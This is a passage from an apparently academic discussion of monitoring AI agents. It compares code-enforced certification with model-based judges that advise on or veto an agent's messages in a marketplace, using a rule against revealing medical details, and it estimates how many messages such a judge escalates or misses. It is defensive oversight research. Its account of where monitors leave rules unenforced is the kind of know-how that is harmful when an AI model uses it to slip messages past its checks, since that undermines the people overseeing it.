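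Bensalem and colleagues agree that exact certification is "preferable where achievable", but think it can't be achieved for the system as a whole, because the model is unpredictable and its environment is uncertain. They acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. The steps in a run affect each other, which rules out the usual statistical methods, and a new model would require new estimates.

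Designers who keep judges advisory can reply that a company often needs to know whether an action is impossible rather than how rarely it happens. Hong and colleagues argue this for leaked patient databases and irreversible payments, where one incident can do severe damage and an attacker may be trying to cause it. On this view, the judge should help the agent put its message in a format that code can check. It might point out that the merchant needs the collection date but not the reason for it, and suggest using the form.

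That answer works for messages that fit the form, but an advisory judge leaves R3 unenforced for the rest. Hong and colleagues themselves accept model-based checks for rules that code can't enforce. How much this matters in practice depends on how many messages the marketplace allows outside the form.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 messages fit it, and 20 of the other 100 would reveal something medical. With the low threshold from the table, a veto judge would send about 52 of those 100 to a person and miss 0.4 revealing ones on average. If the agent wrote all 1,000 messages freely, the same judge would send 429 to a person and miss one. The comparison assumes that the judge is as accurate on the unusual messages as on the routine ones, which is probably optimistic.
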